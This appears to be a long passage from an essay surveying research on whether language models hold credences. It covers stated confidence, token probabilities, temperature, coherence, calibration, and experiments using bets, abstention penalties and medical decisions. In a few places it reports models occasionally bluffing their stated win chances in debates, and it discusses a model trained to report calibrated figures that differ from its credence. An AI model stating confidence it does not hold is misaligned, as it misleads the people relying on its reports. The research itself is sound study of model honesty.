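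The car drove on almost until it hit the pedestrian. Someone who saw only that could have supposed that the system took the road to be clear, took the object ahead to be stationary, or expected it to stay in another lane. The records rule out the first explanation and show that the system's classifications and predictions kept changing. Summarising them as a vague belief about an object, or as a middling credence that she was a pedestrian, would be misleading. The system made a series of definite classifications, which an observer could not have identified from the car's behaviour.

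### Precise sentences from language models

Unlike chess programs and driving systems, language models produce sentences, so an observer can ask them the kinds of question that Nora answered. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug. If a medical assistant built on a language model says that paracetamol is safe for a patient but acetaminophen is not, then the choice of name matters when we report its apparent beliefs, as it does for Sam but not for the dog.

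A model can produce a precise sentence without an equally precise belief guiding its actions. Russell made a similar point in 1926 about people, who may say every Sunday that they are miserable sinners while thinking very well of themselves. Suppose a model states that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. In new conversations, an observer could ask it to approve or reject treatment plans with different doses for otherwise similar patients. If it approves 3.5 grams and rejects 4.5, its choices fit the stated limit. If it approves both and objects only at 8 grams, its choices fit a rougher belief that large doses are dangerous, and the 4-gram limit is closer to what Dennett called an opinion.

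## What a model says: assertions and stated confidence

When a medical assistant says that a drug is safe with a probability of 0.9, it seems natural to take 0.9 as its credence. But the same model can yield other numbers for the same proposition, depending on how a researcher asks. Keeling and Street distinguish three methods and illustrate them with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. (It was David Fincher.)

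### Three ways to get a number

Suppose a researcher tries all three methods on one model, with these invented results:

- The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it answers "95%".
- The researcher asks "Who directed Fight Club?" in 100 new conversations. The model names Fincher 67 times, Quentin Tarantino 24 times and Sofia Coppola 9 times, which suggests a credence of 0.67.
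- The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token, which is 0.72.

Keeling and Street object to treating a single stated figure as evidence of a model's credence, because the figure depends partly on chance. Software samples the reply, so a model that wrote "95%" might have written "70%" on another run. They think many reports could be better evidence than one. If nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 0.95 is a plausible reading, much as a person who is about 95% sure might say 93 one day and 96 the next. But the researcher is then relying on the distribution of answers, which has its own difficulties.

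### Temperature and sampling

How often a model gives each answer depends partly on settings that the user chooses. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that each director's name is a single token, that the logits are 2 for Fincher, 1 for Tarantino and 0 for Coppola, and that other tokens are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Fincher's probability is therefore 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Other temperatures give different results:

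| Answer | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fincher | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Tarantino | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| Coppola | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The weights and the question are the same in every column. If the model's credence were its share of "Fincher" answers, a user could change that credence from 0.87 to 0.51 by adjusting a setting.

The sampling rule also affects how often the model gives each answer. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of leading tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. At a temperature of 1 and a p of 0.9, that set contains Fincher and Tarantino, so the model never names Coppola and Fincher's share rises to 73%. At a p of 0.5, the set contains only Fincher, so the model names him every time.

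Keeling and Street reply that some settings are less arbitrary than others. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones that training adjusted. Setting p to 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. On this view, 67% is a better estimate of the model's credence than 87% or 51%. They add that using these settings only removes a source of distortion. Nobody has explained why the share of answers should match the model's credence.

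This needs explaining, because people do not vary their answers in proportion to their confidence. A student who is 67% sure that the answer is Fincher will write "Fincher" every time she takes the test, since it is her best guess. Learning to predict text encourages a model to match the proportions in which different continuations occur, but fine-tuning that rewards correct answers encourages it to give its best guess every time. An assistant that names Fincher in all 100 conversations could therefore have a credence of 0.99 or 0.5 in that answer.

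### From tokens to propositions

Reading the probability of "True" avoids the counting, but it is still the probability that this token comes next, not a credence about whether Fincher directed the film. The two can easily differ, because a prompt that looks like a quiz about popular misconceptions makes "False" a more likely continuation regardless of who directed the film.

Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving a credence from a model's token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72, "Correct" 0.08, "False" 0.08, "Probably" 0.07 and irrelevant tokens 0.05. The simplest rule takes 0.72 as the credence. A second rule adds the 0.08 for "Correct", which means the same as "True" here, and gives 0.80. A third rule excludes the irrelevant tokens by dividing 0.80 by 0.88, the total for affirmations and denials, and gives 0.91. But this rule also leaves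 out "Probably", which is a good answer to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 7% chance of writing "Probably" with an 80% chance of a plain affirmation.

*Are language models rational?* defends nearly the same rule as a definition of credence for language models. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that p?" and divides by the total probability of assent and dissent. It leaves out phrases such as "I am quite sure", because whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence ought to be a separate question. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies. It also doesn't answer another of Keeling and Street's objections, that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities. A researcher could average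 over many wordings, but would need a reason to think that the average is the model's credence.

For models that reason in writing, the number also depends on when the researcher measures it. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write solutions to mathematics problems. At successive points in each solution, they asked the model whether it could solve the problem correctly. The probability of "Yes", as a share of the total for "Yes" and "No", moved towards 1 when the final answer to this question was "Yes" and towards 0 otherwise. A researcher who measured only at the end would find near-certainty, even if another run might have ended the other way.

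Keeling and Street regard the evidence that models have credences as inconclusive because it has other explanations. A model that can navigate a simulated environment using text commands may be tracking how likely various layouts are, or it may be relying on statistical patterns in language. Probes, small programs trained to read information from the numbers inside a network, can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, but the states they detect might not be beliefs and might not come in degrees. Keeling and Street add that even if models do have credences, all three methods may fail to track them, in which case the attributions in the research literature would generally be false.

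### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for successfully measuring a model's beliefs. A state inside the model can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They examine internal states because they consider the behavioural evidence too limited, but they were writing about models that only produced text, before agents with tools became common.

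The accuracy condition requires the state to be mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer. It excludes states that have little to do with truth, because they could not explain why the model does so well. Accuracy is not sufficient, because other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of examples. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

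Coherence excludes states that depend on the wording. A model that believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and its degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability. A researcher can test this condition without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Again, too many things meet the condition, since "true and easy to verify" behaves almost as consistently as "true".

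Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for different subjects. It excludes a patchwork in which the model represents truths about cities one way and truths about numbers another. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the investigator's convenience. A patchwork might still track the truth, but nobody could use it to find out what the model believes about a new subject.

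The last condition, use, excludes information that is present in the network but doesn't affect its behaviour. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter the internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the state was guiding the advice.

The first three conditions apply equally to the probabilities a model states, and researchers can check them without examining the network's internals. To find out whether a model uses those probabilities, they have to look at its choices.

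### Testing stated probabilities for coherence

Early tests went badly for the models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used combinations of probabilities that should come to zero. For any two events, for example,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both 0.4 and at least one of them 0.8, its answers are inconsistent by 0.1, because the first two should have the same sum as the last two. Zhu and Griffiths found that the models they tested were often inconsistent in this way, with patterns of error similar to people's. When they repeated a question, the models' answers also varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. One explanation of the human pattern is that people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases. With ten cases, the typical error is about 0.16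 for an event with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.09 for one with a probability of 0.9.

The best current models do much better, even on a harder test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models problems that depend on a fact they have to infer. In some of them, a source reports a claim, and the problem shows how often the source has been right before. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. Potash asked for each of these numbers separately, so that the model could not adjust one to fit another. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol were within 1.5 percentage points of the figure implied by its other answers, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 were within 1.9.

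Other models did worse, and Potash reworded the same questions to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to about 6 or 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the gap. One could reasonably describe such a model as having a credence and reporting it noisily. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, and no single set of credences fits its answers.

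All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler problems that stated every probability, because those required only calculation. Some still contradicted themselves on problems built from several linked claims, even when every number was given. The success with plain calculations matters for interpreting *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The study used invented classes of protein, so that the models could not rely on memory, and supplied the starting probabilities. Without written reasoning, models generally broke the rule. Reasoning models got exact results on the simpler problems, and when they could run code, they closely approximated answers that no formula gives. This is impressive, but a model that computes a probability in code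 and reports the output is coherent in roughly the way a calculator is. Problems in which the model has to supply its own numbers are more informative about its credences.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models forecasting questions, such as whether a *Spider-Man* film would score 95% or higher on a review site. A coherent forecaster must consider a score of 90% or higher at least as likely as a score of 95% or higher. They asked related questions both in separate conversations and together in one. Coherence within one conversation is a weaker requirement, since the model's input includes its earlier answers.

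In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they take in evidence. Some ways of incorporating the evidence gave nearly Bayesian revisions, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

An incoherent answer can be more accurate than a coherent one, as an invented case shows. A model says that a patient has a 0.2 probability of having flu, and that a test is positive for 90% of people with flu and 30% of people without it. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 0.43, but the model says 0.6. If the test is really positive for only 10% of people without flu, the correct figure is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.43. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models'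 probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some respects. An interpreter might add that the model's answer of 0.6 reflects something about flu tests that its answer of 30% does not, which makes it harder to say which number is its credence.

A model's confidence can also change without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new information about the world, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. For example, a model might start with 0.6 for option A and 0.4 for option B. If its probability for A rises to 0.7 after it answers A and falls to 0.45 after it answers B, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45, which is still 0.6. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.5 instead, the average is 0.68, so the model drifts towards A just by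 answering. The experiments found this kind of drift in the early rounds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a different problem in longer interactions. As games went on, models' belief revisions matched the ideal ones less closely, both in the beliefs the models stated and in those that probes read from their internals.

### Do the laws of probability apply to models?

*Are language models rational?* asks whether a model that breaks the laws of probability has failed at anything, since a toaster also lacks coherent credences and isn't irrational. It argues that a base model has not failed, because its task is to reproduce patterns in its training text. The people who wrote that text contradict one another, so a model that captures it well may assent to contradictory claims. Fine-tuning for truthfulness gives a model a new aim, which coherence serves.

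The argument for this last step uses the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Tom has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, he scores 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.5, he would score 0.50 either way, which is more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case. This gives anyone who aims at the truth a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on betting.

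One might object that human raters reward what they think is true, which is not always what is true. *Are language models rational?* acknowledges this, and adds that it is hard to tell whether an incoherent fine-tuned model has failed as a reasoner or has succeeded in learning from incoherent text. Training a model on text of known consistency would help to separate these explanations. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language for ranking objects. The models were still incoherent, but gradually became coherent when they trained further on texts they had generated themselves. Contradictions in the training text are therefore not the only cause of incoherence.

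People are incoherent too. Many will judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model be coherent enough for talk of its beliefs to be useful. This is a sensible standard, and the best models Potash tested seem to meet it on his problems. But incoherence counts more against a model than against a person, because we have plenty of other evidence that people have beliefs. Making the same mistakes as people doesn't count in a model's favour either, because a system that had only learned to write what people write would also make them.

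### Calibration and sincerity

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. Her statements can match these frequencies without matching what she believes, so she can be calibrated without being sincere. The same is true of a model. Suppose it gets 80% of a set of questions right. If it has a credence of 0.95 in each answer and says "95%", it is sincere but overconfident. If its developers train it to say "80%" while its credence remains 0.95, it is calibrated but insincere.

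Coherence is how well a model's statements fit with one another, so a model could be perfectly coherent and wrong about everything. In practice, incoherence and error tend to go together. In all seven of Potash's models, the answers that fitted worst with the model's other answers were also further from the correct probability. This is partly arithmetic, because if two ways of working out the same probability give very different results, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

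An experimenter can encourage people to state their credences sincerely, and measure their accuracy at the same time, by paying them $1 minus the squared error of the stated probability. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects to receive 79 cents if she says 0.7, but only 75 cents if she says 0.9. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. Developers could use the same score as a reward in training. That would teach the model which numbers score well, but it would leave open whether those numbers expressed its credence.

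### Is the confidence only an imitation?

Keeling and Street quote a remark by the AI researcher Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This is a serious objection to taking stated confidence at face value. In training text, many people express confidence that Paris is the capital of France and doubt about the date of an obscure battle. A model could learn to write "99%" after the first kind of claim and "60%" after the second without basing either number on any state of its own.

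The two explanations predict different behaviour when the model's knowledge differs from that of the people it might be imitating. If developers teach a model the dates of a hundred obscure battles, an imitator should keep expressing doubt about them, because most people would. A model that reports its own state should become more confident about those battles but not about others.

Fu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They trained seven models on new facts and compared each model's judgement of whether it could answer a question with whether it then answered correctly. They measured the reliability of these judgements as the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All seven models answered more questions correctly afterwards, but the judgements of six became less reliable.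 In the worst case, a model with 3 billion weights, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

We would expect this if the imitation objection were right, but also if the model does assess its own knowledge and its assessment is out of date. In all seven models, further training on the judgements made them more reliable than they had been at the start and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues also disrupted the model's processing of a question and then restored its internal states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network was the most effective at recovering the original judgement. The judgement therefore depends on identifiable states inside the model, although these could reflect how familiar a question looks rather than whether the model knows the answer.

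Another kind of evidence would be whether stated confidence follows a signal inside the model. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A probe of the models' internal states distinguished altered from unaltered problems almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 on the same scale, but the models' answers did not reflect the difference. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When the researchers required a confidence score, the scores collapsed to two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both.

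The evidence does not show that these models knew about the error and concealed it. The probe was no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. When the researchers had a model redo the altered step, the signal became much rarer, but the answers did not improve to match. The signal does not yet qualify as a belief that something is wrong by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Goel and colleagues say they have shown only that the information is present and can be read. Testing whether the model relies on it would require altering the signal directly and checking whether the answer and the stated confidence both change.

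## What a model chooses: bets, decisions and consistency with stated confidence

The simplest way to check whether a model acts on the probability it states is to offer it a bet. If it gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market price implies only 0.4, it should bet that the event will happen. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tried this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

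The first test used a fair coin. A market priced heads at 0.25, and each model had $100 to bet. If utility is proportional to money, the best bet is all $100 on heads, because a ticket with an expected value of 50 cents costs 25 cents. If utility is the logarithm of money, it is a third of the capital. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version right, and only one small open model ever bet on the wrong side.

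The main experiment used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its probability in response to one prompt and placed a bet in response to another, which showed the market's probability. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side that its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. Models mostly chose the same side whether the prompt specified linear or logarithmic utility, so the bets were not random.

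Seeing the market price could explain part of the gap. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 and then learns that the market price is 0.4 might reasonably lower her figure to 0.5. But she should still bet on the event, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The two sides are equally good bets only if she adopts the market's figure. Some models may also have bet on the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. A model that gives an event 0.6 when the market price is 0.8 should bet against it, but would bet for it if it always backed the likelier outcome. The coin test could not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

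Models have had trouble with the language of betting. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers to one set of questions, and for 81% when the researchers shortened the request. Taken literally, those odds imply a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Models may find it easier to choose the size of a stake. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, had models bet a fictional currency on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while answers with tiny stakes were much less reliable.

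Pal and colleagues also tested two more ordinary choices. In the first, models answered trivia questions with a search tool they were told to use only if unsure. Most models searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relation was only moderate, and for some models it disappeared when confidence was measured in one of the ways tested. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and models were similarly only somewhat more willing to give up answers they had less confidence in. GPT-4o did well here despite its poor betting, and the Gemini models did no better than small open ones. Across the experiments, good calibration was only weakly correlated with consistency, at 0.17 on average.

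One possible explanation is that the methods of measuring confidence miss whatever the model acts on. Another is that the model has no fixed confidence to measure. Pal and colleagues suspect that both are partly true.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Declining to answer is also a choice, and an experimenter can set its price. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. A model with credence c in its answer expects c − λ(1 − c) points from giving it, so it should answer only if

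c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.91 with a penalty of 10 and to 0.99 with a penalty of 100.

Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard expert questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, which is appropriate because a penalty is not evidence about the answer. But they also kept answering almost every question. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, well below the threshold for answering, and its choice was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the rule to its stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence therefore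 contained useful information that it did not use. Telling models explicitly to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The stated confidence may still have been a real credence, because a model might give more weight to answering than to points, and training may well encourage that. This is the trade-off between belief and desire that Ramsey's method faces. A preference for answering would explain why a model answers too often at any one penalty. It explains less easily why multiplying the penalty by a thousand has almost no effect, unless points carry almost no weight for the model. In that case, its choices in this experiment are weak evidence about its credences.

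### Private notes and public bets

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions. After each of three speeches, each debater gave a figure from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning and explained it in a private note. In debates between different models, the average rose from 73 to 83 as the debate went on. When models debated copies of themselves, it rose from 64 to 75. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models also became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

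Prasad and Nguyen called the figures bets and told the models to think of them as dollar amounts, but they are closer to stated probabilities than to choices. In one version of the experiment, both debaters could see each other's figures, which gave them a reason to bluff, but there is little sign that they generally did. The average opening figure was 63.5 in public and 64.1 in private, a difference well within chance. Fewer than half of the private notes across the experiment contained a number. When they did, the number differed from the bet in 20.4% of cases in the public version and 17.6% in the matching private one. In some notes, models openly described the bet as strategic, so a few models probably bluffed on particular occasions.

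### Testing a report without knowing what the model wants

In most of these experiments, the researchers had to assume that a model wanted the points or the money. Yamin and colleagues avoid this assumption by collecting a stated probability and a decision about the same patient in separate conversations, and comparing both with the patient's actual diagnosis. They ask whether any nearly rational agent, whatever its values, could hold the stated probability as its credence and behave as the model does. This applies Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a state counts as belief-like only if the model uses it.

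Such an agent has to satisfy two conditions. One is sufficiency, which requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the outcome that the decision reveals. If θ is 1 when the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, p is the stated probability and a is the action, then

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p).

Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and in separate conversations recommends treating 50 of them. If sufficiency holds, about 15 of those 50 should be ill, and about 15 of the other 50. If instead 22 of the patients it recommends treating are ill and only 8 of the others, its decisions carry information about who is ill that its stated probabilities lack. Yamin and colleagues describe such a model as knowing more than it says. Sufficiency does not require calibration. If 40 of the 100 patients were ill,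 with 20 in each group, the stated 0.3 would be too low, but the decisions would still add no information about who is ill.

The other condition is monotonicity, which requires choices to move with the stated probability. Let dₐ be the value of action a when the condition is present minus its value when the condition is absent, and let qₐ(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes that action. Then for any p lower than p′,

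Σₐ qₐ(p)dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′)dₐ.

As the stated probability of illness rises, choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better for ill patients. Suppose d, which measures this relative advantage, is 0 for diagnosing no illness, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 1 for diagnosing illness. At a stated probability of 0.2, a model chooses these actions 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, so the average d is 0.2. At 0.6, it chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the average rises to 0.65. The experimenter does not need to know the real values of d. The model fails only if the average falls at some point as the stated probability rises, for every set of values that doesn't give all actions the same d.

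### Why the two conditions are enough

Yamin and colleagues do not require the agent to choose the best action every time. It chooses the frequencies q of its actions to maximise

Σₐ qₐUₐ(p) − C(q),

where Uₐ(p) is the expected utility of action a and C is a cost that typically discourages the agent from always doing the same thing. With one standard choice of C and two possible actions, the agent takes an action that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 units 95% of the time. Utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence. Otherwise an observer could explain any decision by saying that the agent likes making that decision on that evidence, and the model would not need beliefs about illness at all.

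Any agent of this kind satisfies sufficiency. Its credence fixes the expected utilities of its actions and how often it takes each one. Which action it then takes is due only to chance, which carries no information about who is ill. Risk aversion would not explain a failure of sufficiency, because a risk-averse agent's choices also depend on the evidence only through its credence.

To see why it satisfies monotonicity, compare its frequencies q at credence p with its frequencies q′ at a higher credence p′. At p, it does at least as well with q as it would with q′. At p′, it does at least as well with q′ as it would with q. When we add these two inequalities, the costs cancel and leave

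(p′ − p)(Σₐ q′ₐdₐ − Σₐ qₐdₐ) ≥ 0.

Because p′ is higher than p, the total cannot fall.

Conversely, if a model satisfies both conditions, we can construct a matching agent. Monotonicity guarantees, by a theorem in convex analysis, that the model's frequencies are optimal under some cost function. We give the agent that cost function, take the model's stated probabilities as its credences, and have it act with the model's frequencies. Sufficiency ensures that the agent's decisions are related to illness in the same way as the model's, so the two produce the same pattern of statements, decisions and outcomes and cannot be distinguished using these data.

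Matching some near-rational agent can be easy. A model that deferred every decision would satisfy both conditions, since its choices would reveal nothing and never move the wrong way. It would match an agent that never finds it worthwhile to depart from its habit. Strict monotonicity, where the total rises whenever the pattern of choices changes, is therefore a more informative test.

### Four medical tasks

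Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They drew 200 cases for each task and repeated each prompt five times. A model could diagnose the condition as present or absent, or defer. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task.

Sufficiency failed in all 16. The size of the failure was measured by training a statistical program to predict the diagnosis, first from the stated probability alone and then from the stated probability together with the model's decision. If the stated probability already contained all the information about the diagnosis that the decision carries, adding the decision would not improve the prediction.

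| Model | Average fall in prediction error when the decision is added | Tasks with strict monotonicity | Variation in stated probability between repeats | Change when told how answers will be scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

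The failures are small on average for every model except Llama, but they are larger on heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies did not restore sufficiency, which is unsurprising because rescaling a number adds no information.

Monotonicity held strictly in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with the weaker condition, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it. No model met the strict condition on diabetes.

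The last column of the table shows the results of a check on whether the stated probability depends on how the experimenter asks. In one version of the prompt, Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards stating one's true credence. This changed the figures for three of the models about as much as asking again did. Llama's figures changed about twice as much.

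A separate test measured coherence much as Potash did, by comparing the probability a model gave directly with the probability implied by its other answers about the patient. The gaps were typically much larger than those of statistical programs trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

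That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model could assign slightly incoherent probabilities and still act in line with each one. Coherence also seems to improve with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that each of a model's answers is a noisy sign of a latent belief z between 0 and 1, so they do not treat any single answer as the belief. They test whether that one number can predict what the model will say and do.

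The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model considered a patient, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and decided whether to vote a player out. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. The model had to give a probability for one, pick from five categories of likelihood for two, and make a decision for the other 13.

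For a yes-or-no decision j, the latent belief determines the chance of a yes:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ greater than 0.

The logit of a probability z is the logarithm of its odds, ln[z/(1 − z)]. The two fitted numbers, α and β, determine a threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its choices change around it. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and β is 2. The model says yes 16% of the time when its latent belief is 0.1 and 75% of the time when it is 0.3. If β were 10, it would say yes more than 99% of the time at 0.3. The stronger models came closer to a sharp threshold than the weaker ones, whose curves were gradual and noisy.

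The equation has to be this restrictive for the result to mean anything. If any relation between z and the answers were allowed, the decimal digits of a single number could encode all 16 answers. Requiring β to be positive ensures that a higher latent belief always makes a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder tried more flexible curves and a second latent number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. They let the stated probability vary randomly around z, which fixes the scale of the latent belief without assuming that every statement is exact.

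### The same decision as a threshold, a bet and a cost

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts come in matched sets of three. In each set, a single number r describes the stakes in three ways:

- Say yes if the probability of the event is at least 1/(r + 1).
- Accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not.
- Decide, given that wrongly saying no costs r times as much as wrongly saying yes.

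If r = 4 and the model gives a patient a 0.25 probability of kidney disease, it should recommend screening, because the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. It should also accept the bet, which has an expected value of 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. In the third prompt, it should choose screening, which has an expected loss of 0.75, over not screening, which has an expected loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1. At a probability of 0.15, the answer to all three prompts should be no. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

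GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds are shown, followed these instructions most closely. Weaker models often changed their answer with the description, and in particular tended to require a higher probability before accepting a bet. Suppose such a model accepts the bet at 4 to 1 only when its latent belief reaches 0.35. An observer who applied Ramsey's formula at that threshold would infer a credence of 0.2. The model might be averse to risk, or it might not be applying the odds correctly. Either way, it still becomes more willing to bet as its latent belief rises, so its bets are informative even though the inferred credence is wrong.

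### How well the latent belief predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's latent belief about a new case from its three reports of likelihood, then used that belief to predict all 13 decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions. Their score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across the domains, and the latent belief accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

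Predicting a familiar kind of decision is easier than predicting a new one, so they also tried framings and domains that the statistical model had not seen. They replaced the separate thresholds with the one stated in each prompt, τⱼ, and used the same α and β throughout:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)].

They could fit this equation to, for example, thresholds and costs in the medical and Werewolf cases, then use it to predict bets about social science experiments. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were much less accurate for weaker models. A credence should transfer in this way, but there is no obvious reason why a rule learned from many examples of one kind of prompt would.

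Smolin and Wilder then asked how much of this predictive power a single stated probability captures. Suppose all of a model's other answers predict a decision with a score of 0.90, and its stated probability alone scores 0.87. Chance is 0.5, so the stated probability captures 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. In the study, the figure was over 90% for the best models, but for weak models the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other answers.

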